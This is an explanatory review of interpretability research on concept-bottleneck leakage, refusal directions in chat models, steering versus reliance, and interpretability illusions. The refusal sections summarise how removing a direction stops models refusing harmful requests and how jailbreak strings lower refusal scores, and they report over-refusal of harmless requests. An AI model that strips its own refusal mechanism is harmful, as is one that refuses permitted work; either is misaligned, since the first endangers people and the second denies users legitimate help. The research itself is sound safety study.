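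Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, while Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that some remains. The difference depends on whether the final layer can learn from prediction errors. A model that predicts 112 concepts with 95% accuracy gets five or six wrong per bird on average, and which ones it gets wrong can depend on the rest of the image. A final layer trained on predicted concepts can learn to use these errors. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues train the final layer on true concepts, so it can't learn to use them.

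Some hard models also average their answer over many possible lists of concepts, weighted by probability, so their output still depends on the probabilities. In the example with x, suppose the final layer gives "yes" a probability of 0.57 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The averaged output is 0.57σ(x), which exceeds 0.5 only when x is above about 2. The model again gets nearly every answer right, although the concept should allow only 75% accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* averages in this way, but it also trains the final layer on true concepts, which discourages this leakage.

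### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list every concept that a task will need. If a list of animal features lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a clearer explanation, so a practical model needs some way to use information that the list leaves out.

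The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. These assume that each concept's representation has a part that a person overwrites when correcting the concept, and a remainder. R is all the remainders together, C is the true concepts, X is the input and Y is the answer.

- *Sufficiency* requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything that the input reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts.
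- *Localization* requires that, given the rest of the representation, the overwritten part adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

An example from Parisini and colleagues shows why localization matters. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the number for grade comes to encode spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly overwrites the information about spread. If the leakage were benign, that information would be in the remainder and survive the correction.

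To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the error in the answer after all the concepts have been set to their true values to the training loss. If corrections leave the remainders intact, the lowest achievable value of this error is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The model cannot change H(Y | C), so lowering the error raises I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency. The proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the overwritten number directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

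The main experiment used birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model added 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, and its final layer was a weighted sum of all 522. The comparison model was a bottleneck with independent training, which leaks very little.

| | Leaky model with the added loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUROC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

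The leaky model was also more accurate on average as the number of corrected concepts rose from none to all 22. The paper counts this as higher *intervenability*, although the leaky model also started out much more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the independent one.

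A further experiment used no concept loss. During training, the added term overwrote 22 of the network's units with true concept values and penalised wrong answers. The network became correctable, and the units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81 when left unchanged.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable than the independent one by the field's usual measures. The leaky model's explanation is partial, but a model without leakage would explain no more and would get many more answers wrong.

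### Reasoning with a concept, or having a control for it

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but they are weaker evidence that the model reasons with the named concepts.

Intervenability measures what happens after someone supplies a correct label. The added loss trains the network to use that label well, so success shows that the training worked. The network without a concept loss responds usefully to a true label for "black wing", even though its own unit is a mediocre detector of black wings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a unit whose values stay between 0.50 and 0.51 could have a perfect AUROC and almost no effect on ordinary images, even if overwriting it with 0 or 1 would change the answer considerably.

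The similar weights are better evidence, because a linear final layer applies the same weights to predicted and corrected concepts. Two random sets of five concepts from 22 would share only 1.1 on average, so the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent one when they vary. But the method partly explains the similarity. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that independent training is the limiting case of training with the added loss, since both train the final layer on true concepts.

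The largest weights also don't show how much of the answer depends on the concepts. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1, 500 unnamed numbers each have a weight of 0.1, and all of these inputs vary independently with variance 1. The concepts contribute 5 × 1² = 5 to the variance of the species score, and the unnamed numbers contribute 500 × 0.1² = 5. Half of the variation comes from numbers that a list of the five largest weights would omit. The unnamed numbers have no fixed scale, so multiplying one by ten and dividing its weight by ten moves it down the ranking without changing the species score.

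Because the final layer is a sum, a researcher could use unedited photographs to measure directly how much of the variation in each species score comes from the 22 concepts. That would test how much the model relies on the concept scores. The researcher would still need a separate test of specificity, such as changing a photograph's background and checking that the score for "black wing" stays the same.

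Parisini and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that a model can respond well to corrections because of leakage. They studied the *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A person corrects a concept by selecting one of the lists. The network computes both lists from the image, so it can put more information about the species into whichever one matches the true label. Selecting the correct list then improves the answer partly because that list contains more about the species. The group found this *alignment leakage* in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset, and it was stronger in models trained with more corrections. Alignment leakage cannot explain the result with 22 bird concepts, because there a correction sets a single number to 0 or 1 and leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged.

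The two sides also give different advice for incomplete lists of concepts. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training a flexible classifier on the true concepts. If it is not accurate enough and no more labelled concepts are available, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. In Espinosa Zarlenga's view, this would rule out most real tasks. As a compromise for future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest keeping the number for each named concept minimal and adding a separate number for whatever else the answer requires. This would resemble benign leakage, except that the penalty would enforce the separation rather than leaving it to the network's tendency to learn simple solutions.

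Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections much less effective when new data differ from the training data, but treats the related problem of misleading shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks. Skirzyński and colleagues used robots to test the effect of a missing concept when the data differ in this way. A robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointed or flat, but the concept list named only the six specific foot shapes that occurred in training. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of four new foot shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck model correctly classified 77% of the robots with new foot shapes, compared with 92% of the others.

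Three leaky designs could in principle have recovered the missing information from the image, but even with perfect corrections, none scored higher than an ordinary network's 88%. In the concept embedding model, a probe trained on the new robots identified whether their feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The information had leaked into the model, but in a form that a final layer trained on the old foot shapes could not reliably use.

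## Refusal as a test case for a single direction

Chat models decline some requests, such as a request for help with a crime, and answer most others. Refusal looked like a human category that also exists as a variable inside a trained model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that seemed to control whether the model refused.

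### One direction in thirteen models

The *refusal direction* is a difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues computed many such differences for each model and kept the one that most strongly controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they called it necessary for refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, so they also called it sufficient. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

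The direction also seemed fairly specific to refusal. Removing it hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes. These are close to the topics that models often refuse to discuss.

Later work found the same kind of direction in other languages and in another type of model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. Directions fitted in English, German, Chinese or Thai each controlled refusal in the other languages, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a rotation maps the direction from a transformer, the usual kind of language model, into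 a model without attention, the mechanism transformers use to pass information between words. The mapped direction still controlled refusal in that model.

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A translated request is as harmful as the original, so a direction for harm would carry over between languages just as well as one for refusal. Any direction can be rotated onto any other, so the second result means little unless the same rotation also aligns the rest of the two models' activations.

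A direction can also pass tests that add or remove it when the network does not use the concept the direction is named after, as in the two-number network. Arditi and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction could instead represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

One of their experiments used unedited activations. In a small model, harmful requests had high scores on the refusal direction. When the group appended a string that made the model comply, the scores fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. The requests were equally harmful in both cases, so the score seems to follow refusal rather than harmfulness. But the string also drew the model's attention away from the request, so later layers may have received less information about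 the harm.

### One variable, a family or a switch

At least three accounts of what happens inside the model fit these findings:

- **One variable.** The model computes a single quantity, "refuse", and every refusal depends on it.
- **A family of variables.** The model has a separate variable for each kind of refusal, such as refusing a dangerous request or declining a task it cannot do. Arditi and colleagues studied harmful requests, so they found the variable for those.
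- **A common switch.** Separate judgements, such as "this is harmful" and "this lacks information", feed one later variable that determines whether the reply is a refusal.

| | One variable | A family | A common switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted to different kinds of refusal | Nearly the same | Different | Different, but with a shared part |
| Strengthening one direction | Raises refusal in general | Raises one kind of refusal | Raises refusal in general |
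| Removing one direction | Stops every kind | Stops one kind | Stops one kind if it carries a judgement, every kind if it carries the switch |
| Model registers harm but answers anyway | Should not happen if the variable is harm | Can happen | Can happen if the switch stays off |

### Harmful requests and refused requests

Comparing harmful with harmless requests cannot separate harm from refusal, because a well-trained chat model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one. The labels "harmful" and "refused" therefore almost always match. In the nuisance calculation given earlier, this puts k close to 1, so the difference of means is close to u + w, where u is the effect of harm and w the effect of refusing. If u and w have the same length and a cosine of 0.1, u + w has a cosine of 0.74 with each. Adding u + w to a harmless request may produce a refusal, but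 we can't tell from that whether u or w caused it.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the exceptions, where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They compared activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds.

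At the earlier point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the later point, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, so those same requests lay closer to harmless requests that the model answered. The researchers fitted a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

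Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the group could not tell from refusal rates alone whether the directions represented different things. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

| Request | Normal answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
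| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answers in the way a change in the model's judgement of harm would. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The model still answered that the cake was harmless when this direction was added, so the group concluded that the direction does not affect the model's judgement. But adding it also changed the answer about the bomb to "No", which would mean the model now judged a bomb harmless if the answer reflected its judgement. More likely, the direction favours negative replies, which could also have hidden a change in the model's judgement about the cake. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test.

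In a discussion under the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers confirmed that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No". They said the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model output words associated with refusing. That effect would be narrower than a decision to decline.

Two of their other results support the switch interpretation. Refusal directions were more consistent across types of risk than harmfulness directions, as expected if several judgements feed a common variable. Some prompts designed to get around a model's safety training also lowered its refusal score while leaving its harmfulness score high, so information about harm was present even when it did not lead to a refusal. A detector built on Qwen2's harmfulness activations caught 75% of attacks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard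 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

Later studies mostly agree that models can represent harm and refusal separately, but not on how the two are connected. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This suggests that the model recognises harm early and commits to refusal later. However, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 disappeared before the output, so the study did not show that one causes the other. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late ones, so their cosine similarity at one layer does not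 settle whether they are separate.

The causal evidence also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the test of harm judgements. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B it first seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none when the researchers used pushes of matched size and compared them with random directions. Across four models, they found that refusal depended on information about harm in one and, on correlational evidence, in a second. In a third it depended on moral content more broadly, and in the fourth the result was unclear.

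### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that each model has only one refusal direction. They used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, instead of comparing average activations. They found regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*.

If b₁ points east and b₂ points north, their cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ in which neither λ is negative, so it includes every direction between east and north. With three directions at right angles, the cone is shaped like the corner of a room, extended without limit. The group found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Directions sampled from a cone induced refusal when added and reduced it when removed, though less reliably in cones with more dimensions, especially in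 smaller models.

A cone is consistent with a single variable. Suppose refusal depends only on the score along one direction s, which points north-east. Every direction between east and north has a positive component along s, so adding any of them raises the score.

Removal is a stricter test. If an activation lies along s, removing a direction v leaves a fraction 1 − (v·s)² of its score. For b₁ or b₂, v·s is 0.71, so removal halves the score, which could be enough to stop a refusal. In five dimensions, if s points equally along all the basis directions, v·s is 0.45 for each, so removing one leaves 80% of the score. A single linear variable could still explain the result if refusals were close to their threshold, but this is less plausible for cones with more dimensions.

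Directions at right angles can also affect each other. Removing v doesn't change the score on a perpendicular direction r in that layer, but later layers may use the score on v to compute the score on r. Suppose an activation has a score of 2 on r and 3 on v, and the next layer adds the score on v to the score on r. The score on r rises to 5, but removing v first would keep it at 2.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the usual refusal direction and an optimised one at right angles to it on harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so they proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

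They then found several directions that were nearly independent in this sense and still influenced refusal. Removing several together had more effect than removing one. This result is better evidence for several mechanisms than a cone is, and it counts against a single variable. It does not show whether refusal is a family or a switch, because separate judgements could be independent of each other and still feed the same later variable. The group also notes that it optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

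### Eleven kinds of refusal

Safety is only one reason to decline a request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks:

- **Safety and content policy:** six sets, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give.
- **Missing information:** one set of incomplete requests and one of ambiguous ones.
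- **Inability:** one set of tasks beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio, and one of questions that treat the model as a person.
- **Over-refusal:** one set from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

For each set, they subtracted a model's mean activation on 32 benign prompts from its mean on 32 prompts it should decline. All but the over-refusal set used the same pool of benign prompts. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

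In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

| Pair of directions in Gemma | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime | 0.92 |
| Ambiguous requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities | 0.80 |
| Crime and tasks beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise cannot explain the low values, because directions fitted to different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average cosine above 0.95. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy, the other for missing information and inability.

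Differences in topic could produce such clusters, so the group checked the prompts' topics. Each set covered many topics, and most topics appeared in several sets. The group also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the reason for refusing. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, then refitted the direction and added it, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect. Three reverse rewrites raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. So at least some directions reflect the reason for refusing as well as the topic.

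### Different directions, similar effects

Next, the group added each direction while the models answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything. At lower strengths, the directions raised refusal by different amounts, but the pattern was similar.

| Direction added to Gemma | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
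|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Professional advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |
| Incomplete requests | 100 | 98% | 88% |

The crime direction at strength 30 and the "person" direction at strength 60 gave nearly the same result, although their cosine is only 0.41. One explanation is that refusal depends on the score along a shared direction s. Adding a direction v at strength α raises that score by α(v·s), so a direction with half the cosine to s needs twice the strength for the same effect. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with s, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.49 with each other, which is within the typical range in Gemma.

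At the strength the group used for Qwen, however, the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about their starting rate of 50%.

The directions differed mainly in the reasons the models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the "person" direction replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand and asked for more context. The safety directions produced statements that stealing is wrong or illegal. In Gemma, all the refusals from the "person" direction cited the model's nature or abilities, and 76% of those from the "incomplete" direction cited unclear wording. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama, where the most common reason given under the "person" direction was safety, in 48% of cases.

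The scoring also depends on a human definition of refusal. The group used a classifier to label each response as a refusal or an answer. On responses where three annotators agreed with one another, the classifier matched them 96% of the time. But it counted some clarifying questions as refusals. For example, when someone asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier labelled this a refusal while the annotators disagreed. A stricter definition might show that the "incomplete" direction mostly makes models ask for clarification, which would look less like a common refusal switch.

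Removing a safety direction gave further evidence that refusal depends on more than one variable. Refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but some refusals due to missing information or inability remained in all three models. If several judgements feed a switch, any one of them can be enough to cause a refusal, so the others can still do so after the judgement of harm is removed.

### A shared core and specialised features

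Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features and look for what different refusals share. In Gemma, each layer they examined had 16,384 features. For each of the 11 sets, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on prompts the model rightly refused than on benign prompts it answered, and took the top 1,000. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and they call these the *core*. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists and matched particular reasons or styles, such as legal disclaimers or statements that a request was unclear.

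A few of these features were enough to control refusal. The average direction of the top ten features for a set raised refusals much as the original directions had, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. This fits the idea that each refusal direction combines the core with some specialised features. Adding the direction would then make the model refuse by moving the core, and the specialised features would influence the reason it gives.

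The overlap probably exaggerates how much of the core concerns refusal. Nearly all the sets used the same benign prompts, so a feature rarely active on those prompts could rank highly in every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. The lists are also long enough to include features with only a small difference.

The features' names also depended on the examples. The group asked a language model to name each feature from the prompts that activated it most. One feature was labeled as being about missing input when the prompts came from all the benchmarks, but about malware and publishing private information when they came from a set on crime. The feature may respond to something these prompts have in common, or the automatic labels may be unreliable.

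### Comparing refusals with harm held fixed

Joad and colleagues also made comparisons that come closer to isolating refusal. The usual contrast is between harmful prompts that Gemma refused and benign prompts that it answered. One alternative uses only benign prompts and subtracts the activations for those Gemma answered from the activations for those it refused. Another does the same with only harmful prompts. If activations were simply the sum of a harm part and a switch part, both alternatives would cancel the harm part and give the same direction.

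| Contrasts compared in Gemma | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Usual and benign-only | 0.10 |
| Usual and harmful-only | 0.47 |
| Benign-only and harmful-only | 0.28 |

The last cosine should be close to 1 but is only 0.28. Noise explains little of the gap, because repeated fits of the benign-only and harmful-only contrasts had average cosines of 0.77 and 0.86. The group concluded that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts, not a general refusal direction. The separation was less extreme on XSTest prompts, where the cosine between the usual and benign-only contrasts was 0.39.

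This also affects how to read the "over-refusal" direction in the earlier table. Despite its name, it contrasts unsafe XSTest prompts with safe ones, so harm varies along with refusal. That may be why its cosine with the crime direction was 0.72.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied mistaken refusals more directly, in Llama-3.1-8B. One example is a refusal to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The activations for such refusals stayed close to those for answered requests for the same task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. The shift from answered to wrongly refused requests was small and varied from task to task. Its average had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Removing the direction for harmful requests reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones.

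A family of variables would explain these results most directly. A switch could also explain them if mistaken refusals are borderline cases, where a small change in the switch is enough to cause refusal and differences in wording dominate the average. The refused and answered prompts also differ in content. Refused benign prompts probably contain more alarming words, and the harmful prompts that a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses. A cleaner comparison would use pairs of nearly identical, equally harmful requests where the model refuses only one.

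The idea that a single variable controls every refusal is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. A common switch would explain why such different directions have similar effects, but nobody has yet isolated one that represents the decision to refuse without also representing the reasons for it. If such a switch exists, "refusal" would be the right level of detail for explaining whether a model declines, but too coarse for explaining what it writes. Philosophers call this fit between a cause's level of detail and its effect *proportionality*.

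## When a direction can steer a model that does not rely on it

Adding any of eleven directions at high strength made Gemma refuse almost everything, but Gemma may not use all eleven when it refuses a request without steering. Steering tests only whether adding a direction changes the model's behavior, so it does not show whether the model relies on that direction on unedited inputs.

How much a model relies on a direction v depends on s, the change in output per unit of movement along v, and d, the standard deviation of ordinary inputs' scores along v. Steering measures only s. The variation that v contributes to the output has a standard deviation of about s × d. Suppose one direction has s = 10 and d = 0.01, and another has s = 0.5 and d = 4. Steering both by the same amount makes the first look 20 times as important, but on ordinary inputs the second contributes 20 times as much variation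 (2 compared with 0.1).

A direction that separates examples well may also steer badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. Steering along the direction that best separated the examples raised a compliance score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four separate probes raised the score to 0.530. The second direction is a reasonable choice for controlling the model, but a researcher who keeps whichever direction steers best is selecting for a large s and learns nothing about d.

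### Testing reliance by removal

Amnesic probing, the removal test that Elazar and colleagues developed in 2020 and 2021, has four steps. For part of speech in a language model, they are:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict part of speech from the activations.
2. Remove the direction it uses and train a new classifier on what remains. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.
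3. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how much worse its word predictions become.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, because any large deletion does some damage.

Researchers soon applied similar tests to grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study that erased grammatical number (singular or plural) at different layers of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on the model's subject–verb agreement. According to the review, such experiments provide stronger evidence than probes, which give only an upper limit on the information a model could use.

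A good removal is *complete* (nothing about the concept remains) and *selective* (everything else survives). Klein cites Canby and colleagues (2025) for the point that interventions trade completeness against selectivity. The two-number network, where a and b each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shows why. After a complete linear removal of b, what remains must be uncorrelated with b, so it can only be a multiple of a − 0.9b. The variance of a − 0.9b is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the removal also takes out 81% of the variance in a. Deleting only the number b keeps all of a, but a still largely predicts b.

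This trade-off comes from the correlation in the data, so no fitting method can avoid it. A researcher can reduce the trade-off by collecting inputs on which a and b are unrelated.

Removing a direction can also fail to reveal that a model relies on it if the model represents the concept in more than one place. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably switched the language several models wrote in. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but did not completely erase the language. The paper concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation.

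### A direction that passes every test

Steering and removal can both succeed on a direction that combines two unrelated parts. One part varies with the input but does not affect the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it stays constant on ordinary inputs, but it would affect the output if it changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an *interpretability illusion*.

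Suppose a network copies its input x directly to its output. It also has a side component with two numbers. The first always equals x, but no later layer uses it. Later layers double the second and add it to the output, but it is always 0, so the output is x + 2 × 0 = x.

Now take the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) in the side component. A researcher runs the network on x = 1, but replaces the score along v with the score from a run on x = 5:

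1. The side component is (1, 0) in the first run and (5, 0) in the second. The scores are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83.
2. Adding 2.83 times v to (1, 0) gives (3, 2).
3. The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, exactly what the network gives for x = 5.

The first part of v supplied the difference between the inputs, and the second turned it into an effect. Neither can do this alone.

| Copied from the run on x = 5 | Side component becomes | Output |
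|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The score along v | (3, 2) | 5 |
| The first number | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 |

Removing v doesn't reveal the problem, because it changes (x, 0) to (x/2, −x/2), so the output becomes x − x = 0 for every input. The score along v predicts x perfectly, and both steering along v and removing it change the output. But the network would still work perfectly if the whole side component were set to zero.

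Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one hands something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, pass on which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to find directions that changed the answer when the researchers swapped scores along them between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

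They searched in an *MLP* and in the running total to which it adds its output. The MLP expands the activation to 3,072 numbers, then compresses the result to 768. Because the compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, a large part of the expanded activation can have no effect. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Every later layer reads the running total.

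| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

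A drop above 100% means the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher than the right one. The MLP direction behaves like the side component. Removing the part that later layers cannot read eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the running total keeps most of its effect in the same tests.

The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so this kind of search can succeed even when there is no learned variable to find.

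### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these effects occur but reject the word "illusion". Some of these researchers had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

They mainly argue that the test also rejects good directions. They use the original version of the example, in which the direct route is a third number in the same layer. Each activation is then (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The obvious good direction is (0, 0, 1), which contains only the direct route. Swapping the score along it changes an output of 1 to 5, but swapping along only the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes it to just 1.8. The good direction would therefore count as an illusion under this test.

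This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as the original code does, closes the gap, although the reply states that it would widen it. The output depends on the three numbers only through a single weighted sum, so copying the score along the matching unit vector always gives 5. The suspect direction also gives 5, so the test cannot tell the two apart in this network. The test works only if the direct route is separate from the component being tested, as in the table of swaps above. GPT-2's MLP meets that condition because the running total bypasses the MLP.

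The reply also describes the example in another way. In the side component, the score along v adds x to the output, and the score along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), subtracts x. The network then computes x − x + x. On this view it does use v, but another direction always cancels the effect. Makelov and colleagues agree that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they find the reply's description implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

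A second objection is that the effect is too small. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% right, so Wu and colleagues regard the result as a failure to find anything. They note that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a drop of about 50% in the model's preference for that name, yet the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so changing a single part still matters if it removes half of the preference.

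The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues ran their own search and flipped 70% of answers when they intervened on the running total, but only 4% when they intervened on the MLP. They also criticised another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. In the published version, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

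Researchers can test whether a model relies on a direction by comparing a swap along that direction with a swap of the whole component. If the first swap has a large effect and the second has none, the effect probably depends on a state that the model never reaches by itself.

### A good-or-bad direction in a maze

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a single direction for decodability, specificity, sensitivity and reliance. Earlier that year, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov proposed that training a language model on mazes recruits a "functional welfare axis", a direction that tracks how well things are going for the model. People might use such a direction to monitor a model's welfare, so it matters whether the direction tracks good and bad outcomes or something that accompanies them.

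In the study, a language model moves through a maze written as text. At a fixed point, a wind carries the model onto a tile worth either +15 or −15 points, regardless of its moves. In some runs, the model gets a warning three moves ahead that identifies the tile. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation after bad outcomes from its average activation after good ones, then tested the direction on new mazes.

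**Specificity.** A direction for good outcomes should give the same reading however the model is given information about the outcome. The group varied whether the model had received the warning, and whether its score change after the wind was shown as a number or a sentence. By then, the model's input included the outcome with or without the warning. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Fitted on → tested on | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-oss-20B |
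|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers → numbers (no warning) | 0.670 | 0.692 | 0.579 | 0.942 |
| Numbers → sentences (no warning) | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.930 |
| Warning → warning | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.751 | 0.886 |
| Warning → no warning | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.711 |

The group divided each AUROC's excess over 0.5 by the excess in the original condition. For Qwen3-4B, moving from numbers to sentences gave a ratio of 0.148/0.170, or 0.87, and the ratio was at least that high for all four models. Moving from runs with a warning to runs without one gave ratios of only 0.24 to 0.55.

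Part of the second drop occurs because outcomes are harder to read in runs without a warning, even with a direction fitted to those runs (first row). Relative to that row, the direction fitted to runs with a warning keeps about half of the available signal in both Qwen models and GPT-oss, and all of it in Gemma. The history still matters in three of the four models, but less than the original ratios suggest.

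In another test on Qwen3-4B, the group edited transcripts in which the text after the wind gave only the landing position. Swapping the warnings between good and bad runs slightly reversed the average difference in their scores one turn after the wind, while swapping the landing reports removed only 18% of that difference. The warning was the clearest statement of the outcome in these transcripts, so this result alone does not show that the direction tracks history rather than outcome.

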